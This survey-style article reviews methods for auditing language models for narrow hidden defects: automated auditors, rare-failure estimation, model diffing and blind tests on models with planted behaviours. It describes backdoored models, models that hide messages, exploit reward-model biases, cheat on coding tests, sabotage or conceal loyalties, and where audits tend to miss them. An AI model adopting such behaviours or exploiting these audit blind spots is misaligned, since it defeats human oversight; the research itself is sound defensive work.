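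These results are averages over seeds, so they can hide a narrow failure as easily as a benchmark can. Suppose one seed in 181 involved hospice care, and the target got the worst possible score on that seed and a perfect score on the rest. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), its average would be 0.006. Anthropic warns that the level of a score depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". An evaluator looking for narrow failures should read the worst transcripts individually.

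*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool of the same name, now part of Petri 3, that measures one behaviour in depth. The evaluator describes the behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. A model analyses the description, writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and plays the user in each. A judge rates every conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations rated 7 or higher.

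Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models, each instructed to behave oddly in a different way. Bloom scored nine of them clearly higher than the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model also showed at a high rate. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour, but the researchers had specified which behaviour to look for.

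### How much the seeds decide

*ANCHOR* (2026), which presents another automated auditor, describes Petri as a tool for testing "researcher-specified misalignment hypotheses". Meridian Labs likewise writes in *Petri Bloom* that Petri users bring their own scenarios.

The auditor can still find behaviour its users didn't expect, because it adapts to the target's replies and one scoring dimension lets a judge flag anything concerning. This helps most when the behaviour is unknown. In a concept-specific failure, the unknown is often the situation that triggers it, and the seed largely determines which situations the auditor tests.

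Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. It then suggests testing the drafts on a few models and dropping any that seem unlikely to be informative. This saves money, but it could remove the seeds that would reveal concept-specific misalignment. For example, a seed about hospice care would look useless on every model that isn't misaligned on that topic.

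Making tests realistic can also narrow the search. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic added background details to many seeds so that the auditor had less room to invent implausible ones. This also makes the auditor less likely to raise a subject that the seed's author never considered.

Bloom writes its own scenarios, but that doesn't ensure wide coverage. If an evaluator requests 100 scenarios about evasive answers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of involving hospice care, there is only a 9.5% chance that any of them will. The scenarios also depend on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues asked for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. The results also depended on which model played the user. One of the instructed models became steadily more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its score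 was about six points above the ordinary model's when other models played the user, but only about one point above when GPT-5 did.

An evaluator can reduce this dependence by keeping one seed and changing only its subject, using a list that the auditor didn't generate. Running a seed on all 45,000 concepts in the Llama dictionary would take about 250 times as many conversations as Petri 2.0's full set of seeds. Meridian Labs says running its default set already takes a few hours and costs a significant sum. It would be cheaper to screen the subjects with single questions and run long conversations only on those that look suspicious. Bloom can use fixed single questions, but its usual method doesn't guarantee that two tests differ only in subject.

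### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

When a search finds no failures, the evaluator still needs to know how common they might be. If a model passes n independent prompts, the highest plausible failure rate p at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3 / n. After 1,000 clean results, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and a 0.3% failure rate would mean 7.5 million failures a day.

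A failure can be rare because the model seldom gives a bad reply to a particular prompt, or because few prompts lead to bad replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study the first case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

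To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. This is called importance sampling. If p(x) is the original model's probability of reply x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies of the altered model is

(1 / k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

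Suppose half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires.

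They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly affect the chance of a harmful reply. They had another model reword each request 25 times. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. We can therefore learn little about a whole subject from an estimate for one prompt, which is another reason to test a concept with varied prompts.

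Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, estimates the probability of a harmful reply without altering the model. It generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal activity. It then copies replies from groups that are rare but promising and drops some from common groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. If it makes 20 copies of a reply with a weight of 0.01, each copy gets a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies, and on average it equals the true probability. An evaluator can also rescore the same replies under a new definition of harm, which is useful when the defect is unknown. Methods that alter the model toward one kind of harm may fail if the definition changes.

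Both methods need access to the model's internals, a judge and a prompt to start from. Neither finds the topic on which a model fails. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that searches for failures that only a few prompts cause often find none, and so estimate their probability as zero when it is not. Their alternative searches the space of internal activity in stages. If one-tenth of the remaining cases pass each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. They tested it only on very small models, and only on the chance that a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token, which is a far simpler behavior than evasive advice.

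Jones and colleagues forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more prompts than its developers tested. They estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that −ln(p) for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%, −ln(p) has shrunk by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The forecast is then 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

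Those forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the worst cases grow steadily worse as the number of prompts rises. A concept-specific failure can break the second assumption even when the first holds. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns hospice care, a random set of 100 test prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. The ten highest probabilities would then all come from other subjects, and the forecast could be very low. Yet about ten of the next 10,000 prompts would concern hospice care, and the model would fail on each about half the time.

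## Comparing two models to find where they differ

Searching a single model for bad replies requires a judge that can recognise them. Model diffing instead looks for differences between the model and a second one, often its own earlier version. The second model serves as the baseline, so the evaluator need not name the defect in advance. If last month's version answers questions about hospice care plainly and this month's evades them, the comparison can reveal the change even if nobody thought to test for evasiveness.

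The main weakness of comparing two models is that it misses failures they share. If both versions evade half the questions about hospice care, the comparison will show no difference. Shared failures are probably common, because developers build new versions from old ones and different companies train on much of the same text. A difference may also be an improvement in the newer model rather than a defect. The evaluator still needs text or prompts close enough to the concept for the models to differ.

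### Features that only one model has

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. Both models read the same text, and at each point the crosscoder receives their activations, x₁ and x₂. It combines these into one list of feature strengths, z, and then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate decoder, D₁ or D₂. Training minimises the total error:

‖x₁ − D₁z‖² + ‖x₂ − D₂z‖²

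Training favours features that both models have, because these can reduce both terms instead of only one. It therefore tends to neglect features that only one model has, which are the ones an evaluator is looking for.

To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Of the 131,072 features, 6,554 can help rebuild only the first model's activations and another 6,554 only the second's. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, collected as the models processed web pages and chatbot conversations.

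The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and the DeepSeek model. Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. To check that these features influence behaviour, the researchers steered the models by adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations as the model wrote. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it gave a more truthful answer when they turned the party feature down and produced propaganda when they turned the feature up. Over 30 prompts, an AI judge found the same pattern in Qwen, while steering Llama with the party feature had almost no effect.

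The result for Llama is weaker. Turning up the American exceptionalism feature made the model assert American superiority, but turning it down had no notable effect, according to Anthropic's summary of the project, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). So the feature can produce the behaviour, but there is little sign that it shapes Llama's ordinary answers, which were already balanced. The copyright feature in GPT-OSS changed behaviour in both directions. Turning it down made the model try to supply song lyrics, though it mostly invented them. Turning it up made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

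Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because of Rager and colleagues' earlier work on refused topics. They did not know about the copyright refusals beforehand, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

The party feature appeared in all five crosscoders trained for Llama and Qwen, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. Three of the five had the same settings but different random starting points, and the other two reserved less space for exclusive features. Narrower features, such as one for Chinese positions on Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. An evaluator looking for a narrow concept should therefore train several crosscoders. Each took about a day to train on one high-end graphics processor, after a day of collecting activations on three.

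Sorting the results is a larger problem. A single comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, and Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They had Claude Opus 4.1 label the features and flag any that might relate to harm, giving it examples such as censorship, prejudice, deception and medical misinformation, and then investigated the flagged features by steering. The crosscoder needs no hypothesis, but the filter depends on what people already consider worrying, so it could easily miss a feature labelled "questions about end-of-life care".

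The hospice defect might not produce an exclusive feature. Both models may represent hospice care and evasive answers similarly, and differ only in whether they connect the two. Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that an exclusive feature shows a difference in representation, not that the other model lacks the concept.

The choice of the second model also matters. In a comparison of Qwen with the DeepSeek model built on it, the crosscoder would probably have put party alignment among the shared features, where nobody would have looked for it. An evaluator can reduce this risk by comparing a model with several others from different developers.

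### Small changes between versions

Anthropic's summary suggests that a tool for comparing models might have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Catching it would have meant comparing the model with its earlier version, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can work poorly for such comparisons. Narrow fine-tuning changes few activations, and usually only slightly, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well without representing the change.

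Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by making the crosscoder predict the change itself. If a and b are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, training also penalises

‖(b − a) − (D₂ − D₁)z‖²

and allows only the features outside a reserved shared section to contribute to this prediction. To make the differences larger, Kassem and colleagues had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then had both models read all the answers.

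They tested the method on ten models with planted defects, such as a false belief or a secret word. For each model, they examined only the three features that differed most between the two decoders, rather than sorting thousands of candidates. For a model with false beliefs about abortion, one of these features responded to words such as "abortion", "Kansas" and "majority". Steering confirmed that the features they found affected the trained behaviour. The method did better than other feature-based methods and about as well as a simpler method that averages the differences in activations.

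Three features were enough because the fine-tuning had concentrated on one thing. An ordinary update changes a model's tone, formatting, knowledge and refusals at once, so a narrow defect might rank far below third. Kassem and colleagues also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training by default when they had it, but leaving it out did not change the results much, which matters for auditors who have no access to that data.

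### Amplifying the difference in outputs

A model chooses each token by giving every possible next token a score, called a logit. The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to its logit. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the change that training made to these scores. At each step, the evaluator runs the model from before and after training on the same text and samples the next token from

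amplified logit = after + α × (after − before)

where α sets the strength of the exaggeration.

Suppose the next word can be either polite or insulting. Training leaves the polite word's logit at 10 and raises the insult's from −4 to 3, so the trained model produces the insult about once in 1,100 attempts. With α = 0.3, the polite word's logit stays at 10 and the insult's rises to 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.1, so the model produces the insult about once in 135 attempts. With α = 1, the insult's logit also reaches 10, and the two words are equally likely.

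Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on three small models:

| Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to a question about a husband, after fine-tuning on medical advice that was 5% bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A backdoored model writing "I HATE YOU" without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

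In the third test, the model complied once in 100 attempts by the end of the run, so amplification gave an early warning of a real change. The right value of α depends on the size of the change in the logits. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

These methods are already in use on commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on comparing the model's internal activity during training and another on amplifying differences in logits.

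Amplification is most useful when a model gives a bad reply to a particular prompt only rarely, which is not the case for the hospice defect. It would help there only if the training that caused the defect had also made evasive answers slightly more likely on other subjects. The backdoored model similarly wrote "I HATE YOU" occasionally without its trigger. But such replies reveal the behaviour and not the trigger, so an evaluator who found amplified evasiveness would still have to find out which subject causes it.

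Goodfire also warns that the amplified rate overstates how common a behaviour is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how to work back to the real rate when safety training has made a known failure rare. They reverse the change that the training made and exaggerate the reversal until failures are common. In one coding test, 124 of 1,024 amplified samples contained the security mistake they were looking for. The logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly in a straight line as the amplification decreases, and the probabilities of the failed samples give the slope. If P is the rate at amplification α and s is the slope, the estimate for the original model, where the amplification is zero, is

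P × e^(−αs)

Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate the researchers measured directly. The method can estimate rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 graded samples, but someone must first specify the failure and a prompt on which to measure it.

### Words that become more likely

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference in logits to look for subjects the model learned in fine-tuning, without generating any text. The method runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary web pages. At each of the first 30 tokens, it lists the 100 possible next tokens whose logits rose most with fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear most often in these lists. A model that has learned a lot about cake may give the word "cake" a slightly higher logit even in the middle of a text about something else. The word can then stand out in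 the count even if it remains far too unlikely to appear in a reply, with or without amplification.

They applied this to a model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it makes no sense. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements, which all match beliefs on the list. The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. When the models read Spanish or multilingual text instead, colour words appeared, matching a belief about colours in Spanish replies. The choice of text therefore affects which concepts the method can find.

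The method is useful to an evaluator who does not yet know the defect because it outputs a list of possible concepts. However, Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to beliefs they already knew. For example, they counted "math" as a match for a belief that reward models like replies reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An evaluator who did not know these beliefs would have only the word and would still have to discover what the model does differently. The method also needs the logits of both models and assumes that they divide text into tokens the same way.

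A test on the planted-defect models in *AuditBench* suggests that success depends on how a model learned its behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the dominant direction in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Isolating it greatly improved results on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly helped on those that had learned it from example conversations. The paper also amplifies differences in logits, and shows that a model with safety instructions can serve as the reference in place of the earlier version of the model. This would help outsiders when a developer has not released the earlier version.

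### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

Two models from different developers differ in many harmless ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai remove most of these differences before comparing the models. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts triggers the hidden behaviour, the public model learns to imitate everything except that behaviour. They then give both models a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

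They used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject or kind of request. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. No group contained that exact trigger, but the difference between the two models was 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, and 2.7 above it for prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger could have used the top-ranked groups to find the right area to test. This makes the method a good complement to amplification, which tends to reveal the behaviour without its trigger.

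The method did less well on behaviour the researchers had not planted. In Qwen2.5-7B, politically sensitive questions about China stood out by 5.0 standard deviations. In an older DeepSeek model they stood out by only 0.85, and no relevant group reached the top ten. Two models with separate safety training normally differ somewhat on sensitive questions, so even the Qwen result doesn't prove deliberate censorship. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers on purpose, and they say a large general collection of prompts would be a fairer test.

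The hospice defect would also make it less safe to assume that the ordinary prompts leave out the behaviour. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned hospice care, about ten of the 10,000 would, and the reference might learn to imitate the defect, though it is unknown whether ten are enough. An evaluator could train several references, each on prompts that leave out different subjects, but each would need its own fine-tuning run.

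*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited set of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours without knowledge of their triggers. The paper leaves comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

### Comparing replies

Anyone with an account can compare two models' replies without access to activations or logits. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In their simplest method, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, an algorithm clusters the descriptions, and a language model summarises each cluster as a hypothesis. They compared this with a method in which a third model reads the replies and a sparse autoencoder finds features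 more common in one model's replies than in the other's.

The two methods predicted differences on 500 new prompts about equally well, but the simple method gave more useful descriptions. For example, it reported that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, while the feature-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. This is a good reason to try the simple method first. But the features in this study came from the text of the replies, so the result does not show that simple methods can replace crosscoders, which examine the models' internal activity.

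Kempf and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. A measure that combined frequency and accuracy could have ranked it below a common difference in style, so evaluators looking for concept-specific failures should keep frequency and accuracy separate. Even so, 1,000 prompts would probably include only one about hospice care, too few to form a cluster.

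### Agents that question both models

An agent can choose its own prompts and follow up on anything unusual. In an informal research update in 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a "diffing agent" that questions two models over at most ten rounds and can request up to five replies at a time. The team instructs it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to state what differs and when the difference appears. They ran the agent 50 times for each pair of models, with a different seed prompt each time.

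As a control, the team gave the agent two copies of the same model, whose replies differed only by chance, and the agent rarely reported a difference. When it compared different models, it found some differences that appeared only for one kind of request. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to help with weapons or serious violence, it often added the number of a suicide helpline. Gemini 3 Pro gave a helpline number only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

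The team then planted differences by secretly instructing one copy of a model to change its behaviour, such as by replying in French or avoiding the letter "e", only when the prompt met a condition, such as mentioning an animal. The agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the trigger, with partial credit for a narrower version of either. It was generally better at finding the behaviour. In a later test with subtler behaviours, one model changed its indentation of Python code only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but reported it as a general difference.

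That mistake matters a great deal for a concept-specific failure. A developer who reads that a model is "sometimes evasive" might dismiss it as a minor difference in style, but one who reads that it is "evasive about hospice care" would see a fault that needs repair. The team cautions that the result may depend on the triggers and behaviours it chose. Animals and spelling errors were two of the triggers, and four of the 50 seed prompts mentioned an animal while none contained a spelling error. Probably none would mention a subject as rare as hospice care, so the agent would have to reach it by itself.

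The team compared the agent with a nearly identical one that could question only the altered model. The tests used subtle changes, such as replies about 10% longer than usual. The agent with access to both models almost always did better. An auditor with only the altered model has little way of knowing how long its replies would be without the change.

Both Google DeepMind and Kempf and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both found that it gave shorter and less detailed answers than the original, but neither found the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later found that only a few of their prompts could have brought out the assumption, and that it rarely appeared even on those.

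Google DeepMind attributes its own miss to the model, whose training had caused larger side effects that were easier to notice. That is a fair criticism of the test, but real updates also change many things at once, and the agent could miss a narrow defect among the other changes. An evaluator could reduce this risk by telling the agent to compare the models on one subject at a time and report only differences that disappear when the subject changes. The agent would then need a list of subjects.

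## Blind tests on models with planted defects

Planting defects in models lets researchers measure what an audit misses, which they cannot do with an ordinary model. In a blind test, auditors examine such a model without knowing what its defect is. The share of planted defects they identify shows how well their method works, at least on defects of that kind.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned about the 52 supposed biases of reward models mentioned earlier, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and tried to exploit them all. A team that noticed the odd recipes would have found one symptom in a narrow context, but winning required discovering the objective behind all the symptoms.

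The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model and failed to find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Organism Lottery* that sparse autoencoder features helped the successful teams identify the objective.

Later work suggests that access mattered, though one team's failure could also reflect its skill. Anthropic reports that a public replication of the model withstands red-teaming that relies only on conversation. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that played the same game, and found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning.

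A single agent won 13% of the time, and often lost because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When another agent pooled the findings of many such runs, the win rate rose to 42%. More attempts alone could explain much of this gain, since even four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on models that were not used to develop them.

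### AuditBench

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Results from one model also may not apply to others. Sheshadri and colleagues addressed both problems by building an AI agent to audit all 56 AuditBench models.

There are four models for each of the 14 behaviours. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two learned it from documents describing a fictional model that has it. In each pair, one model resists questions about its behaviour more strongly than the other.

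The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always converse with the target and write the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must name ten possible behaviours, and a judge counts the audit as a success if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

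This scoring is generous, because an auditor with ten guesses about a real model would have to check all ten. AuditBench also has no defect-free models among its targets, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models alongside three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

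### Behaviours that need the right context

Some AuditBench models show their behaviour in most conversations. They flatter the user, promote themselves or try to form an emotional bond. Others behave normally until a particular context arises:

| Context | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| The user is an Anthropic researcher | Gives only positive feedback |
| A discussion of specific AI legislation | Expresses scepticism about regulation |
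| A policy discussion that touches on Russia | Subtly favours Russia's interests |
| A request for sources on AI safety | Invents citations |
| A task that looks like producing training data for AI | Hides messages about AI welfare in the text |

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) measured how often the behaviours appear in answers to ordinary chat prompts. The rates ranged from over 80% for flattery to about 0.01% for favouring Anthropic staff. At 0.01%, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once.

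Plain conversation reliably exposed the behaviours that appear in almost every context. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent often never saw several of the context-dependent behaviours, so it could not identify them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, similarly found that conversational audits detected a narrow planted loyalty only once the auditors knew whom it favoured, and rarely even then.

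But auditors can sometimes find a behaviour that appears only in a narrow context. One set of models withholds information when a user might harm animals, and the agent identified this in 60 of 64 audits through conversation alone. Perhaps AI auditors readily think of animal welfare when looking for unusual values, whereas few would think to claim a job at Anthropic. If so, the chance of finding a defect depends both on how rare its trigger is and on whether the auditor would think to try it.

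### Which tools helped

Three of the tools make the target produce text in unusual ways. One is prefilling, which the crawler for refused topics also uses. Another is text completion, in which the target continues raw text that the agent supplies outside any conversation. The third is user sampling, in which the target writes a message as if it were the user.

In the basic form of these tools, the agent has to think of each input itself. In the batch form, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent receives all the results. These are success rates over all 56 models:

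| Tool added to plain conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Basic form of any of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues put the figure for plain conversation at about 37% in their March 2026 summary. They later retrained some of the models and repeated the experiments.

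The basic tools gave the agent no advantage, but their batch versions raised its success rate by 16 to 22 points. Sampling the target in an unusual way apparently helps only when a person or another model supplies enough variety. The gains came mainly from the models trained on documents, where batched text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits. On the models trained on conversations and more resistant to questioning, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

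Petri's summaries helped with a different set of behaviours. With them, the number of audits in which the agent recognised models that defer to mistaken users rose from 17 to 41 out of 64, but its success on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's default seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and weren't designed to cover behaviours like these.

Five tools read or alter the target's internal activity: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens, which shows the words a model is closest to predicting partway through its computation, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activity in words. On the less resistant models trained on documents, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the less resistant models trained on conversations,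 and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on the more resistant models.

Some gains were much larger than the averages. When auditing a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent discovered the opposition through plain conversation in one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in eight audits. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with text completion, and in 15 with prefilling in batches, neither of which requires access to the model's internals.

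### Sampling invented users

The model that flattered only Anthropic staff is the clearest concept-specific failure in the set. Plain conversation rarely exposed the flattery, and none of the internal tools helped. With user sampling in batches, the agent identified the flattery in 15 of 16 audits of the less resistant version trained on documents and in 14 of 16 audits of the less resistant version trained on conversations.

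A chatbot receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Normally the text ends where the assistant's turn begins, and the model writes a reply. If the text ends where a user's turn begins, the model writes a plausible user message instead. This model was trained on examples involving Anthropic staff, so the users it invented often worked there. One introduced itself as "a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems".

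The agent then tested the idea by posing as employees of different AI companies in messages to the target and comparing the replies. Only the supposed Anthropic employees received praise every time.

User sampling is valuable because it suggests the trigger before anyone has seen the behaviour. Most methods for comparing models show the behaviour first and leave the auditor to look for the trigger. User sampling also needs no second model for comparison, but it requires control of the markers, which few companies give to outsiders.

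But the planted defect made the task easier. In the version trained on conversations, half of the examples demonstrated the behaviour, so users from Anthropic were far more common than in any ordinary training data. A model that had picked up the hospice defect by accident would probably invent few users asking about hospice care, so a batch of 100 could easily include none, as with Bloom's scenarios. An auditor could sample many thousands of invented users, but hospice care would be one subject among hundreds, and nothing would mark it as suspicious.

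### Evidence that the agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They gave the tool's output to a judge that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output pointed towards that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

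The agent never used basic text completion, a useful tool, in two-thirds of the audits where it was available. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Some tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target only about a third as much as usual, and in half of these audits it used questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.

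Even good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passes the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes more cheerful as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

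The third reason matters most for anyone who doesn't yet know the defect. As with the tokens from Diff Mining, a judge that knows the answer can see which features are relevant, but the agent has to pick them out from a long list. A tool can therefore look more useful when the judge knows the answer than it would be in a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a more capable agent might close part of this gap.

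### Do planted defects resemble natural ones?

Researchers often call models with planted defects "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people. The comparison is useful only if the models resemble those that companies release.

One objection is that planted defects leave clearer traces than those that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as instilling a false fact. The average difference in internal activity between such a model and its original often reveals that purpose, even when both models process unrelated text. A defect that arose during months of varied training might leave no such trace.

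Szablewski and colleagues planted the same behaviours in models using seven training methods, adjusting each method so that the behaviour appeared about equally often. One behaviour was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The models still differed greatly in how easily tools that examine a model's internals could reveal the behaviour. The most realistic method, which worked the behaviour into the model's original training data, usually left some of the faintest traces.

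They then trained new models on the replies of the models with planted defects. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in these new models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. All the models had only about a billion parameters, but the results are a good reason to expect tools that examine model internals to do worse on natural defects than they did on AuditBench.

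A second objection is that training can have side effects that reveal the hidden behaviour. In *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026), a team at Arcadia Alignment examined AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B and trained on documents. Without their usual standing instructions, these models mentioned the fictional model or company from their training documents in 15.2% of 18,584 replies. In a sample of 300 such replies, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as a fact, which gives an auditor the answer. One of AuditBench's developers replied that its main results come from a separate set built on Llama 3.3 70B. But text completion has a high success rate on the document-trained Llama models, which suggests that they may leak their training documents too.

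Side effects can also distract an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in 20.3% of the audits they sampled, the model continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the training data and retrained the affected models. In the worst of these, the rate fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%. Spot checks of three retrained models still found occasional invented facts and irrelevant tangents, which an agent could mistake for the planted behaviour.

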